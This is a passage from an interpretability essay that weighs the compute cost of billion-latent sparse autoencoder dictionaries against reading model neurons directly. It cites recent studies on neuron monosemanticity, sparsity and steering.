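Templeton and colleagues found two kinds of extra latents in the larger dictionaries they trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Some divided a concept more finely, so one San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Others, such as a group of earthquake latents in the two larger dictionaries, represented new concepts and had no counterpart nearby in the smallest. A billion-latent dictionary would presumably have many of both kinds, but only latents for new concepts fill gaps like the missing London boroughs.

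Interpreting the dictionary would then mean describing a billion latents, which would take about 220,000 node-hours at the labeling rate estimated earlier (derived). The 13 million node-hours for training would be enough to run the 61-layer study of a Kimi-sized model more than 370 times (derived). For most research questions, covering many layers at a moderate width looks like a much better use of the time. A dictionary of 100 million latents would be a sensible next step for a team that specifically wants rare concepts, since it would fit in a small INCITE award.

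The labs that trained the largest dictionaries have turned toward other work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published the same month as Gemma Scope 2, DeepMind's team describes moving from ambitious reverse-engineering toward problems where it can measure progress directly. The team had also published negative results for autoencoders on practical tasks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, away from decomposing whole models and toward investigating misbehavior and detecting reasoning that models don't write out. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, so the shift isn't evidence that wider dictionaries would fail.

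### Could researchers read the neurons instead?

Dictionaries are only worth their compute if the model's own neurons are hard to interpret. Templeton and colleagues tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. They had Claude 3 Opus write explanations for 100 random latents and 100 random neurons, then use those explanations to predict new activations. The latents were significantly more interpretable. For 82% of the latents they checked, no neuron in an earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent, so the dictionary's latents weren't just copies of neurons.

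Several researchers now argue that neurons are much easier to read than that. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay by Cammarata from Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Cammarata thinks that researchers mistook a kind of gradual growth for superposition. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters. Those inputs look unrelated to someone who sees the neuron only at the end of training. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% depends on how one defines a single job.

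The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer numbers. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used each description to tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and adds the word "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. That weakens the 2024 comparison, which judged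 neurons by their activations alone.

Neurons have also done reasonably well in practical tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples.

The main difficulty is how many neurons a model uses at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's 2.9% limit to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. The largest model therefore used about 4,600 per layer (derived), while autoencoders typically have at most a few hundred active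 latents at each place. This comparison somewhat favors autoencoders, because replacing activations with their reconstructions can do much more damage than a 2.9% rise in loss. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found neurons to be as sparse as autoencoder latents for tracing how a model produces a particular behavior.

It is also unclear how far Goodfire's results generalize. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted similar tokens together. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the labs knows whether the methods work on the labs' unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of the work to carry over.

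A model's neurons need no extra training, but they can't replace every dictionary, because the residual stream, where most of the largest autoencoders were trained, has no neurons of its own. Gemma 3 27B has about 1.3 million neurons, and labeling them all would take roughly 300 Frontier node-hours at the earlier rate (both derived). A team could try that before requesting the millions of node-hours that a billion-latent dictionary would need.
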